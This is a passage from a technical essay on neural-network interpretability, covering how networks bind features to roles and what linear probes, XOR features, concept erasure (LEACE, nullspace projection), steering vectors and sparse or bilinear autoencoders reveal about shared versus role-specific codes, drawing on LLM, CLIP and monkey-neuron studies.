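In their survey, Lee and colleagues warn that each study defines a feature by its own dataset, so two features that look identical may differ. For example, "red" in pictures of single objects could easily differ from "red" in crowded scenes. Wattenberg and Viégas describe how the same thing might happen in a transformer with a layer that adds to each token's vector a copy of the previous token's vector, transformed by a matrix *A*. If *v* is the direction for toxic content, a probe trained on many tokens might learn *v*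 + *Av*. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt could learn *Av* alone if that token is always a harmless function word. Each probe might be accurate on its own training data.

### The exclusive-or inside a product

The same calculation works for any two yes-or-no properties. Code each as 1 or −1, call them *a* and *b*, and take the outer product of (1, *a*) and (1, *b*):

```
[ 1   b  ]
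[ a   ab ]
```

The product contains *a* and *b* themselves, as an additive code would. It also contains *ab*, which is 1 when the two properties agree and −1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or of the properties, up to a change of sign. If a linear map then writes the four entries into an activation vector, the result is

*h* = *c* + *au* + *bv* + *abw*

where *c*, *u*, *v* and *w* are fixed vectors. In a purely additive code *w* is zero, and no linear probe can read the exclusive-or with more than 75% accuracy. A probe for "*a* or *b*" reaches 75% because it is right for three of the four combinations.

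Suppose we train a probe for *a* only on examples with *b* = 1. Switching *a* from −1 to 1 then moves the activation by 2(*u* + *w*), so the probe's weights point along *u* + *w*. When *b* = −1, the same switch moves the activation by 2(*u* − *w*). The change in the probe's score is

2(*u* + *w*)·(*u* − *w*) = 2(|*u*|² − |*w*|²)

If *w* is shorter than *u*, the probe transfers, though with a smaller gap between its scores. If they have the same length, it falls to chance, and if *w* is longer, the probe gives the opposite answer. (This assumes that *v* is at right angles to *u* and *w*, so that changing *b* doesn't shift the threshold.) When *u* and *w* are at right angles, dividing by the gap in training gives

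(|*u*|² − |*w*|²)/(|*u*|² + |*w*|²)

When *w* is half as long as *u*, the result is 0.6. This is the case of the cube and the sphere, with colour as *a* and the choice of object as *b*. The shared part of red is 80% of the squared length and the role-specific part is 20%, so the difference is 0.6. The part of the code that binds a colour to an object is an exclusive-or feature.

However, finding a term for *ab* isn't evidence that a network multiplies anything. Two properties have only four combinations, and we can write any four activation vectors in the form above by choosing *c*, *u*, *v* and *w* to fit. The important measurement is the length of *w*.

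### Marks's experiments

This became a practical worry in January 2024. Rohin Shah had suggested that when a language model represents two features linearly, it tends to represent their exclusive-or (XOR) linearly too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks (2024) tried to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* but confirmed it in every case tested.

The main experiment used statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and their negations, about 1,500 of each. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then took activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop. Linear probes could read whether the speaker was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. They could also read the exclusive-or of "Alice" and "not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements,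 although the model has no obvious use for it. After Marks subtracted each group's average activation from the negated and un-negated statements, the probes could no longer read "not" but could still read its exclusive-or with "Alice".

This alarmed Marks because it implied that, if *u* and *w* are at right angles and equally long, a probe trained on statements by Alice should perform at chance on statements by Bob. When tested, a probe for truth transferred well from Alice to Bob, but less well from plain statements to negated ones. The most natural explanation is that *w* was usually shorter than *u*. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth or seventh.

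That explains why probes still work, but not why the exclusive-or is there. To check whether a large network might produce it by chance, Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or no longer exceeded 75%. Marks favored the explanation that the model computes many useful features that correlate slightly with combinations such as "Alice and not", and that a probe can add these features up. Marks also considered that early layers might compute many combinations in case they are useful to later layers.

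Readers suggested a simpler mechanism, that the model may compute *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, for instance because the two features compete for the same attention heads. The displacement for *a* would then change with *b*, and that change would be *w*. Readers also reported replications with less clear results. A preliminary attempt on product reviews with another model reached at most 75%, and in the small model Pythia-70M the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only at the last layer.

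Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, later found a concrete version of this in a toy network. Newgas trained one layer of neurons with a linear readout to compute "both are on" for every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for each input, one positive and one negative, apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, one for each combination of weights. A linear combination of the classes' responses can give any function of the two inputs, including the exclusive-or, which the network was not trained to compute.

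Reading the exclusive-or takes larger weights than reading a single input, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will mostly use the single input. In Newgas's worked example, counting each class of neurons once, the squared size of the weights is about four times as large for the exclusive-or (|*u*|²) as for the single input (|*w*|²). A probe trained at one value of the second input would then keep 54% or 70% of its gap at the other, depending on the training value. This plausibly explains why Marks's probes transferred, but it doesn't show where the exclusive-or in language models comes from. Newgas got similar readouts from a layer with random weights, whereas shuffling LLaMA's weights had removed the effect.

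Negation shows how an exclusive-or can mislead a probe. For statements about cities, truth multiplied by negation gives whether the city and the country belong together. A probe trained on plain statements can't separate this match from truth, and if it relies mainly on the match, it will get negated statements backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes failed on negated statements, and concluded that the probes were probably tracking something that only correlates with truth. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry some related information. A direction for truth could even exist alongside a longer one for the exclusive-or. But this is a weaker explanation for the failure of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which failed even when the training data included other negated statements.

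Marks also worried about the number of features. The product of (1, *a*), (1, *b*) and (1, *c*) has eight entries, including *abc*, and with *n* properties there are 2ⁿ. If a network represented all of these equally strongly, a list of its readable features would be useless as a guide to how it works. Wattenberg and Viégas, more hopefully, suggested that networks might use exclusive-ors for binding. But the speaker and the word "not" in Marks's experiments have no obvious need for binding, so the experiments show that interaction terms can appear without it.

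### Generalisation and binding pull against each other

Neuroscientists have a standard measure of this kind of transfer, which Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call cross-condition generalisation performance in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. One trains a linear decoder to read a variable, such as context, under some conditions, such as rewarded trials, and tests it under conditions not used in training, such as unrewarded trials. Ordinary held-out accuracy is less demanding, because the test examples come from the same conditions as the training examples. A companion measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions along which the variable changes under different conditions. It would be 0.6 for the colours of a lone cube and a lone sphere.

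Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas of monkeys that had learned two sets of rules for responding to four images. The rules switched without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of the current context. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear decoders could read nearly all 35 splits, but only a few of the decoders generalised.

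Context is the clearest case. A decoder read it with about 90% accuracy both from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just after an image appeared and from the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared. Cross-condition generalisation was at chance in the first case and about 80% in the second, a difference that ordinary accuracy could not have shown.

The same thing happened in an artificial network that Bernardi and colleagues trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. Linear decoders could read all 35 splits of the digits from its last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, but only the two splits it had been trained on generalised significantly. The other 33 are presumably by-products of having eight well-separated clusters, much like Marks's exclusive-ors.

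There is some evidence that generalisation matters to behaviour. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, generalisation for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three areas. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not significant, but its estimates were much noisier, so the contrast is weaker than the significance results alone suggest.

Cross-condition generalisation can't show binding, however, when each trial has only one context, one value and one action. It is then the equivalent of testing on a lone sphere. With two objects, the binding depends entirely on the part that generalisation has to overcome. The two scenes with swapped colours differ by

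(*r*_cube − *r*_sphere) ⊗ (red − blue) = 4*w*

with no *u* in it. Lengthening *w* separates the scenes but makes a probe transfer less well from the cube to the sphere.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on the noise. The next table again assumes noise that leaves a probe 99% accurate on the lone object it was trained on, and keeps the role vectors at length 1. The last column shows how accurately the best possible classifier can tell the two swapped scenes apart.

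| Role cosine | Colour probe on the other lone object | Telling the swapped scenes apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 85% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |

A network whose roles have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 would do well on both. It would lose little by not making the roles fully independent, and it would gain a colour direction that mostly works for new objects. It could do even better if it could also increase its activations while the noise stayed the same.

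Something like this compromise shows up in monkeys choosing between gambles. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024), Johnston, Fine and colleagues analysed 929 neurons from five brain regions that respond to reward. Six macaques saw one offer on the left of a screen and one on the right, a second apart, and then chose one by looking at it. To choose well, they had to bind each value to its side, which a plain sum of value and side vectors can't do for two offers at once.

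In all five regions, the directions for the value of a left offer and a right offer were less aligned than noise alone would explain, but they were still positively correlated in every region except the posterior cingulate cortex. Johnston and colleagues split the geometry into a linear distance, which corresponds to *u*, and a nonlinear distance, which corresponds to *w*. They proved that misbinding errors depend only on the nonlinear distance, while errors in generalising from one side to the other fall as the linear distance grows and rise as the nonlinear distance grows. With more features, or more values per feature, it is harder for a code to keep both kinds of error low.

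Three of the regions balanced the two kinds of error about evenly. The posterior cingulate favoured binding, while the ventral striatum favoured generalisation and had no significant nonlinear distance. When Johnston and colleagues trained a decoder on offers from one side and tested it on the other, its errors closely matched the theory. They did not test the predicted misbinding rates as directly.

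The monkeys' mistakes provide some indirect support. When a monkey chose the worse offer, activity in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex gave a weaker signal of which side had the better offer. The signal for whether the first or second offer was better was not significantly weaker. This would be consistent with the monkeys having attached the values to the wrong sides, although the posterior cingulate result comes from only two recording sessions.

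Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, studied the same problem in people playing a pursuit game. The players' hippocampal neurons had to distinguish the player's own position from those of the prey and the predator, and many responded to mixtures of these. A population needs such mixed responses to have a nonzero *w*, although they can look untidy in a single neuron.

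## What should ablation and steering do under each reading?

Researchers have to change a network's activations to test whether it uses the colours that a probe can read. These changes should have different effects under the shared, unrelated-pairs and bilinear codes.

The two readings differ in how many dimensions ablation must remove to erase colour. In a shared code with two colours, changing any object's colour moves the activation vector along the same line, so removing one dimension erases colour everywhere. In a bilinear code, changing the colour of object *i* moves the vector by *r*ᵢ ⊗ (red − blue). If *k* objects have independent role vectors, these displacements span *k* dimensions, and some colour information survives until all *k* are removed. With *m* colours that have independent vectors, the differences between colours span *m* − 1 dimensions, so erasing colour means removing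 *m* − 1 dimensions in a shared code and *k*(*m* − 1) in a bilinear one. For the Othello board, that would be 2 versus 128 of the model's 512 dimensions. Removing a quarter of the activation space could damage the network for reasons unrelated to the board, so the experiment should include a control that removes 128 other dimensions with similar variance.

Unrelated pairs also take *k*(*m* − 1) dimensions, so counting dimensions can't distinguish them from a bilinear code unless the role vectors span fewer dimensions than there are roles. For example, the cone's role vector was a weighted sum of the cube's and the sphere's, so removing the cube's and the sphere's colour directions would also erase the cone's colour, even if the researcher never looked at a cone.

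| Edit | Shared code | Unrelated pairs | Bilinear code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions to remove to erase *m* colours | *m* − 1 | *k*(*m* − 1) | *p*(*m* − 1), if the roles span *p* dimensions |
| Remove the cube's red–blue direction | Sphere's colour lost | Sphere's colour kept | Sphere's colour kept, but weaker if the roles overlap |
| Remove the cube's and the sphere's | Cone's colour lost | Cone's colour kept | Cone's colour lost if its role is a weighted sum of theirs |
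| Add the cube's red–blue displacement | Every object shifts | Only the cube shifts | Only the cube shifts, if the network unbinds exactly |

### Removing the count or the binding

Suppose a researcher removes just one direction from a bilinear code. Take two objects with role vectors at right angles, *r*₁ = (1, 0) and *r*₂ = (0, 1), and let *s*ᵢ be 1 if object *i* is red and −1 if it is blue. Multiplying the matrix *B* by (red − blue) from the right gives the colour part of the code, *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂, which splits into a sum part and a difference part:

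*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ = ½(*s*₁ + *s*₂)(*r*₁ + *r*₂) + ½(*s*₁ − *s*₂)(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The direction *r*₁ + *r*₂ is the mean "red" direction, the one a researcher would get by averaging over objects.

| Scene | Colour part | Sum direction removed | Difference direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Only the first red | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Only the second red | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
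| Neither red | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Removing the mean direction makes "both red" and "neither red" identical, so no linear readout can still count the red objects. The two mixed scenes don't change, and the network can still tell which object is red in them. Removing the difference direction makes the two mixed scenes identical and leaves "both red" and "neither red" unchanged. A new probe for the first object's colour would be 75% accurate after either ablation, so the researcher has to look at the accuracy for each scene separately to see which distinction was lost.

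The cube and the sphere behave the same way even though their roles overlap, because the sum and difference of two vectors of equal length are always at right angles.

With *k* roles at right angles, the mean direction carries only 1/*k* of each role vector's squared length. Removing it turns each *s*ᵢ into *s*ᵢ − *s̄*, where *s̄* is the average over all objects, and this has the same sign as *s*ᵢ unless all the objects are the same colour. If the colours are random and there is no noise, a probe for one object's colour is still right with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 75% for two objects, 94% for four and over 99% for seven. Someone who removed "the red direction" from scenes with many objects would therefore see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that direction.

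Noise makes the loss uneven across objects. In a scene with nine red objects and one blue one, *s̄* is 0.8, so the signal for each red object shrinks from 1 to 0.2 while the signal for the blue one strengthens from −1 to −1.8.

### Erasing colour with a label that ignores roles

Researchers usually use an erasure method to find the direction from labelled activations, so the labels determine what it removes. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every label has the same average activation. For two labels, removing one direction, the difference between their averages, is enough. The LEACE method does this while changing the activations as little as possible.

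Suppose the data are lone cubes and lone spheres, half of each red and half blue, with colour as the label. The difference between the averages is *r̄* ⊗ (red − blue), which is the mean direction again. After the erasure, the colour part is (0.2, −0.4) for a red cube and (−0.2, 0.4) for a red sphere. These average to zero, so a standard linear probe trained on all the objects does no better than chance. But the erasure leaves the exclusive-or of colour and shape, so a probe trained only on cubes still labels every cube correctly and mislabels every sphere.

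He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this. If the data fall into two groups and an attribute's directions in those groups aren't parallel, LEACE leaves the attribute linearly readable in at least one group. They also measured what remained in a network's representations of chest X-rays, where the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube and the groups were patients with and without a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a linear probe given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups, where 0.5 is chance. A variant that erases the attribute within each group lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483.

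This isn't evidence that the tube has a different direction in each group, because having a tube was strongly correlated with group. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. The difference between the averages then mixes the two properties, so LEACE misses part of the tube direction even if the groups share it. The probe also used the same weights in both groups. According to He and colleagues' equations, an exact LEACE erasure can leave a signal with the same sign in both groups only if attribute and group are correlated. A test for a shared "red" should therefore make red equally common among cubes and spheres.

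Repeating the erasure doesn't necessarily help. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier works. With balanced cubes and spheres, the first round removes the mean direction. The second classifier then fails because only the exclusive-or is left, and the method stops with the colours still readable within each shape.

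Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this problem, noting that a method could hide gender across a whole dataset of people while leaving it readable among the nurses. In their refinement, each round trains a classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. In a bilinear code, the equivalent would be to train on one kind of object per round, which could eventually remove all *k* directions.

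The number of rounds is a poor estimate of how many dimensions a concept has. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors from 100% to 49%, and described gender as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable results with a single projection based on the difference between class averages. One reason may be that a classifier's weights are a readout, and removing a readout can leave much of the displacement in place, where the next classifier can detect it.

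### Steering one object or all of them

The example starts with a blue cube and a blue sphere, and assumes that later layers read their colours with the exact unbinding vectors. The table shows how much red and blue those layers would read for each object after different additions.

| Added to the activation | Cube (red, blue) | Sphere (red, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *r*_cube ⊗ red | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
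| *r*_cube ⊗ (red − blue) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| *r̄* ⊗ (red − blue) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2*r̄* ⊗ (red − blue) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Adding the pair direction for "the cube is red" affects only the cube, but leaves it both red and blue. A clean change needs a filler swap, *r* ⊗ (*f*_new − *f*_old), which also takes the old colour out. Lee and colleagues edited Othello boards in this way, and Zhang and McCoy used the same kind of difference to edit sentences. Swaps for different objects can simply be added together. But one has to know the current colour, because applying the same swap to a cube that is already red gives 2 red − blue. (Swapping binding IDs is a different kind of edit, which changes which entity goes with which attribute and leaves the attributes alone.)

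The mean direction shifts every object's colour, but only by 1/*k* of a full change. To fully change the colour of *k* objects at once, a researcher has to multiply it by *k*. If the roles are at right angles, the resulting vector is √*k* times as long as the one that changes a single object, or eight times as long for 64 roles. Adding a vector that long may take the activations outside the range in which the network works normally. Steering could therefore be weak because the vector is an average over many roles, even if the network uses colour. Comparing lone red objects with lone blue ones gives this averaged vector, while comparing scenes where everything is red with scenes where everything is blue gives one of the right length.

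In a shared code, a steering vector for color has its full effect on every object, and no vector can change only the cube's color. Steering a single object is therefore good evidence against a shared code, but only if the edited activation vector represents both objects. If the model represents them at separate tokens, editing the cube's token could change only the cube's color even with a shared direction.

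Spillover is harder to interpret because it can occur even in a bilinear code. If later layers read colours with the role vectors instead of the unbinding vectors, changing the cube's colour shifts the colour they read for the sphere by 0.6 of a full change.

### Vectors that predict and vectors that control

Steering with the weights of an accurate probe for one object can also change another object's colour. The best probe for the cube's colour has the weights *u*_cube ⊗ (red − blue), with *u*_cube = (1, −0.75). In a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere, adding 0.64 times this vector changes the cube from blue to red exactly, but it also shifts the sphere by 0.6 towards blue, leaving it 0.4 red and 0.6 blue. The probe ignores the sphere because its weights partly oppose the sphere's direction, so adding those weights to the representation pushes the sphere's colour the opposite way from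 the cube's.

Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best vector for predicting a behaviour isn't the best one for steering it, and they cite several reports of this. They suggest that echo features, the several vectors that a binding code can create for one concept, make the discrepancy especially likely. In their toxicity example, a probe may learn only *Av*, the transformed copy of the previous token's toxicity direction *v*. But the next word may depend more on the current token, in which case subtracting *Av* would do little. The best edit would subtract some of both *v* and *Av*, in proportions that a researcher has to find by experiment.

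Here the mismatch comes from how later layers use *v* and *Av*, which could be at right angles, whereas in the cube example it came from overlapping roles. Wattenberg and Viégas present the idea as conjecture, and a probe that relies on a chance correlation would also predict well and steer badly. To test the idea, they propose looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many redundant features. The test should use features that were not used to fit the transformation, since a matrix can map any small set of independent vectors to any other.

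### Sparse autoencoders and product terms

Echo features are a particular concern for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If the dictionary has a separate entry for red in each role, a researcher who finds and removes only one of them would affect only one object.

Zhang and McCoy showed that such a dictionary of separate features can come from a simpler set of shared parts. They built autoencoders directly from tensor-product fits, with one feature for each pair of a word and its grammatical role. Their sentences had 77 possible subjects, the same 77 possible objects and 5 verbs, so there were 159 pairs. Across six models, the constructed autoencoders explained 96% of the variance on average. At least 94.9% of the time, a pair's feature was more active on a sentence that contained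 the pair than on one that didn't. An ordinary autoencoder, however, doesn't recover the shared parts.

Two recent methods add products to the autoencoder itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual linear method of detecting features but add terms for pairs and triples of active features when reconstructing the activation:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + Σ *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*b*ᵢⱼ + (terms for triples)

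Here *z*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, and *b*ᵢⱼ is an extra direction that appears when *i* and *j* are both active. For example, "star" and "coffee" together can add a direction for Starbucks. To avoid storing a separate vector for each pair, PolySAE multiplies two short feature vectors entry by entry and passes the result through a linear map, so the pair directions are compressed tensor products.

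Across four language models, single PolySAE features classified texts with F1 scores about 8 percentage points higher than ordinary ones. Reconstruction was no better overall, which is some evidence against large product terms that an ordinary dictionary can't represent. This evidence is weak because a dictionary with 16,384 entries can already include many pairs.

PolySAE also can't solve the binding problem with features for colours and shapes alone. The two scenes with swapped colours activate the same four features, and the decoder multiplies these features after their pairing is lost, so it computes the same products for both scenes. PolySAE would need features such as "red in the first slot" to tell the scenes apart.

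The steering experiments don't test the product terms either. Koromilas and colleagues added the sum of two ordinary feature directions, *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ, to GPT-2's activations, such as those for Canada and oil, and checked whether a related compound such as "Keystone" became more likely. It did in 230 of 324 cases, and PolySAE's directions worked better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of 27 concepts. But the edit left out *b*ᵢⱼ, the part specific to the combination. Adding or removing *b*ᵢⱼ alone would be a more direct test.

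Bilinear autoencoders use products of the activation's entries to detect features. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes features that are linear in these products, so combining two of them gives another feature of the same kind. One such feature could replace all the echoes of red. In the running example, it could measure the squared length of the activation's component in the red plane, which equals 1 when only one object is red, 3.2 when both are, and 0 when neither is. It also identifies the whole plane that one would have to remove to erase red from both objects, which a single direction does not.

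In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the language model Qwen 3.5. Features that could combine several directions gave lower reconstruction error than features limited to one, and five dimensions captured most of these combined features well. This favours features with several dimensions but is not specific evidence for roles, since a circle of weekdays would also need more than one dimension. Individual features agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders that differed in how strongly training favoured sparse features, while the subspaces they covered agreed more than 90% at similar settings. Ablating a whole subspace is therefore more likely to replicate than ablating one feature. Dooms and colleagues leave such causal tests to future work.

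### Which failed ablations count against a shared direction?

Suppose a researcher removes "the red direction" and the network still gets colours right. The simplest explanation may be that the estimated direction was off. If it is 20° from the true one, a third of the displacement's length survives, which is plenty for a probe when there is little noise. The network may also have a backup copy of the colour at another token, or recompute it in a later layer. To check for this, the researcher can train a new linear probe at the same token and layer immediately after the edit. If the probe can't recover the colour but the behaviour persists, a copy elsewhere is the likelier explanation. The network may also read the colour non-linearly, using information that a linear probe could miss. After their 35 rounds, Ravfogel and colleagues could still recover gender with 85% accuracy using a small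 neural network.

Removing one direction can also fail to erase colour because there are more than two colours. Ten colours can span nine dimensions even when all roles share a code, so the test is whether erasing colour takes more dimensions when there are more roles.

An ablation that works on one shape but fails on another counts against a shared colour direction. Suppose that removing a direction found on lone cubes stops the network from using the colour of cubes, but has little effect on spheres at the same layer and the equivalent token. The edit was strong enough, since it worked on cubes, and a backup copy of the colour could explain the result only if it existed for spheres but not for cubes. Repeating the test with a direction found on spheres would rule out the possibility that spheres are simply easier.

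Training a new probe on cubes after the edit and testing it on spheres can also help distinguish a shared direction from a bilinear code. If an inaccurate edit leaves part of a shared direction behind, the remainder points the same way for cubes and spheres, so the probe transfers. If the edit removes the mean direction from a bilinear code with two roles, the remainders point in opposite directions and the probe reverses the labels on spheres. The test works best with few roles, because the cosine between two remainders is −1/(*k* − 1) for *k* roles at right angles. For 64 roles that is about −0.016, which would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

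In scenes with several objects, if the code is bilinear, removing the mean direction should hurt most when all the objects have the same colour and least when the colours are evenly mixed. A backup copy should help about equally in both cases. The test has to include both kinds of scene, because a bilinear code can't be distinguished from a shared one when all the objects have the same colour.

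## What do networks that hold a whole structure in one vector show?

Some networks have to fit a whole structure into one vector. A recurrent network that reads a list one item at a time has only its final state from which to reproduce the list. An image encoder returns a single vector for a whole picture. These networks test the three codes most directly, because any record of which filler goes with which role has to be in that one vector.

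In most of the networks researchers have examined, the vector for a whole structure is close to a sum with one term for each filler in its role. This is consistent with a bilinear code, but also with a code that gives each filler-role pair its own unrelated vector. There is much less evidence that networks build the terms from parts shared across pairs, because most published fits had enough dimensions to reproduce any table of pair vectors.

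### Sums of pair vectors

In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to encode up to six digits in a 60-dimensional vector and then decode the vector to repeat the digits. They approximated these vectors with a tensor product followed by a linear map. Then they gave the approximations to the decoder, without retraining it, and counted how often it still produced the correct digits.

The method requires a guess about what the roles are, and six guesses were tested. For a network that read and wrote from left to right, counting positions from the left gave 87% accuracy, counting from the right gave 11%, and using both counts together gave 99%. Assigning every digit the same role, which turns the code into a plain sum, gave 0.1%. For networks that read and wrote the digits as the leaves of a tree, roles based on position in the tree gave 96%, and every other choice gave less than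 10%.

A good fit isn't guaranteed. None of the six schemes fitted networks that read and wrote in both directions at once, though these networks were also worse at the task. When the task was to sort the digits, which makes their original order irrelevant, a plain sum reached 89% and no other scheme exceeded 92%. The networks seem to have recorded bindings only when the task required them.

Zhang and McCoy applied the method to language models. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and they approximated each sentence's vector with one term for each occupation and one for the verb. The approximation explained 90–94% of the variance in three embedding models, which are designed to summarise a text in one vector. It explained only 64–74% in three ordinary language models, where they used the last layer's activation at the full stop.

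The sentences differed only in those three words, and the fit could give each word its own vector in each role. Apart from fitting error, the missing 26–36% must therefore come from interactions, in which one word's effect on the activation depends on the other words. No sum of pair vectors can represent these interactions, whether or not the pair vectors are products. The interactions may not matter for the models' behavior. In one of Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks, the fit missed 17% of the variance, but the network still reversed every test list correctly when given the fitted vector.

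Zhang and McCoy used activation patching to test whether language models use the structure. This method copies an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and checks whether the answer changes to match the first prompt's. One prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other replaced "linguist" with "actor". They computed one prompt's activation from the other's by swapping the subject in the fitted code, then used the result in place of the copied activation. Over all layers and token positions, the effects of the computed and copied activations correlated at above 0.999 in each of three models and differed by about 0.001 on average. Both figures probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat, since in any one layer patching has a large effect at only a few positions.

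The larger limitation is that the fit used 128 dimensions for 82 words and 4 dimensions for 3 roles, which is enough for every word to have an unrelated vector in each role. The experiment therefore shows that changing the subject moves the activation the same way whatever the verb and object are, which is additivity across roles. It doesn't show that the vector for "linguist" as a subject has anything in common with the vector for "linguist" as an object, and the edits never changed an object.

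The same problem affects the linear probes that Zhang and McCoy constructed from their fits. These probes reuse the same filler vectors for every position, so Zhang and McCoy suggest that ordinary probes may also draw on shared filler representations. But the fits had more dimensions than there were numbers or positions, so they could still arrange the numbers differently at each position, which makes the reuse only a matter of notation.

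### Encoders that keep little binding

McCoy and colleagues also fitted four sentence encoders of the time and found that a plain sum of word vectors approximated them fairly well. For InferSent, an encoder trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the plain sum had an error of 0.19, and the best structured roles reduced it only to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is the error of a fit to random vectors. The reduction was larger for two encoders that process sentences as trees, from 0.27 to 0.17 and from 0.25 to 0.18.

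Structure also mattered on one practical task. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the encoders' vectors whether one sentence follows from another, then replaced those vectors with the fitted ones. For SPINN, one of the tree-based encoders, the classifier gave the same answer in 76% of cases with tree roles but only 58% with a plain sum. On three other tasks, such as rating film reviews, structured roles made no marked difference. The researchers tentatively concluded that the encoders represented a bag of words plus some incomplete structure, perhaps because their training seldom depended on structure.

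A similar problem turned up in CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Martha Lewis and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2022, were among those who found that CLIP recognises the attributes in a picture of several objects but often fails to match them to the right objects. They also had difficulty getting binding to generalise to new combinations. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) located the failure in the comparison between pictures and captions. A probe can recover which attributes belong together from either the image vector or the text vector alone.

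Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*. They first showed that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. When each object's vector was allowed to depend on whether the object came first or second, the sum explained 92% of the variance for captions and 84% for one set of images. The figures for untrained encoders were 69% and 53%, so much of the fit doesn't depend on what CLIP learned.

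The sum also works for editing. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, then checked whether the result was closest to the vector of the intended scene. For computer-generated pictures of simple solids, it almost always was, including 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of a single object.

They then subtracted the average vectors for the attributes in each scene, leaving only what was specific to the combinations. The accuracy of new linear probes on the image vectors fell from 94% to 5% for separate attributes, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects. This is what we would expect if each pair vector has a part it shares with other pairs and a part of its own that carries the binding. CLIP's vectors therefore contain bindings, which leaves the question of why its two encoders don't agree on them.

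### Position marked by magnitude

A vector can be a sum of pair vectors without being easy to read. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents an extreme case as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers trained gated recurrent units, a common kind of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30. Even the smallest networks, with 48 hidden units, repeated 95% of sequences without error.

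Csordás and colleagues then tried to change tokens in the stored sequence in three ways. They looked for a separate subspace for each position, then one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
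|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled token difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The difficulty of the edit doesn't explain the result. The first test was harder because it replaced about half of the positions at once, while the other two replaced only one. But the second test still failed in the two smallest networks.

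In their account, a token in the small networks keeps the same direction wherever it occurs, and the length of its vector marks its position. They call this an onion representation because the network reads the largest vector, removes it, and then reads the next largest, like peeling off layers.

Suppose there are two tokens, *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), and three positions with scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence *abb* becomes

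1(1, 0) + 0.4(0, 1) + 0.16(0, 1) = (1, 0.56)

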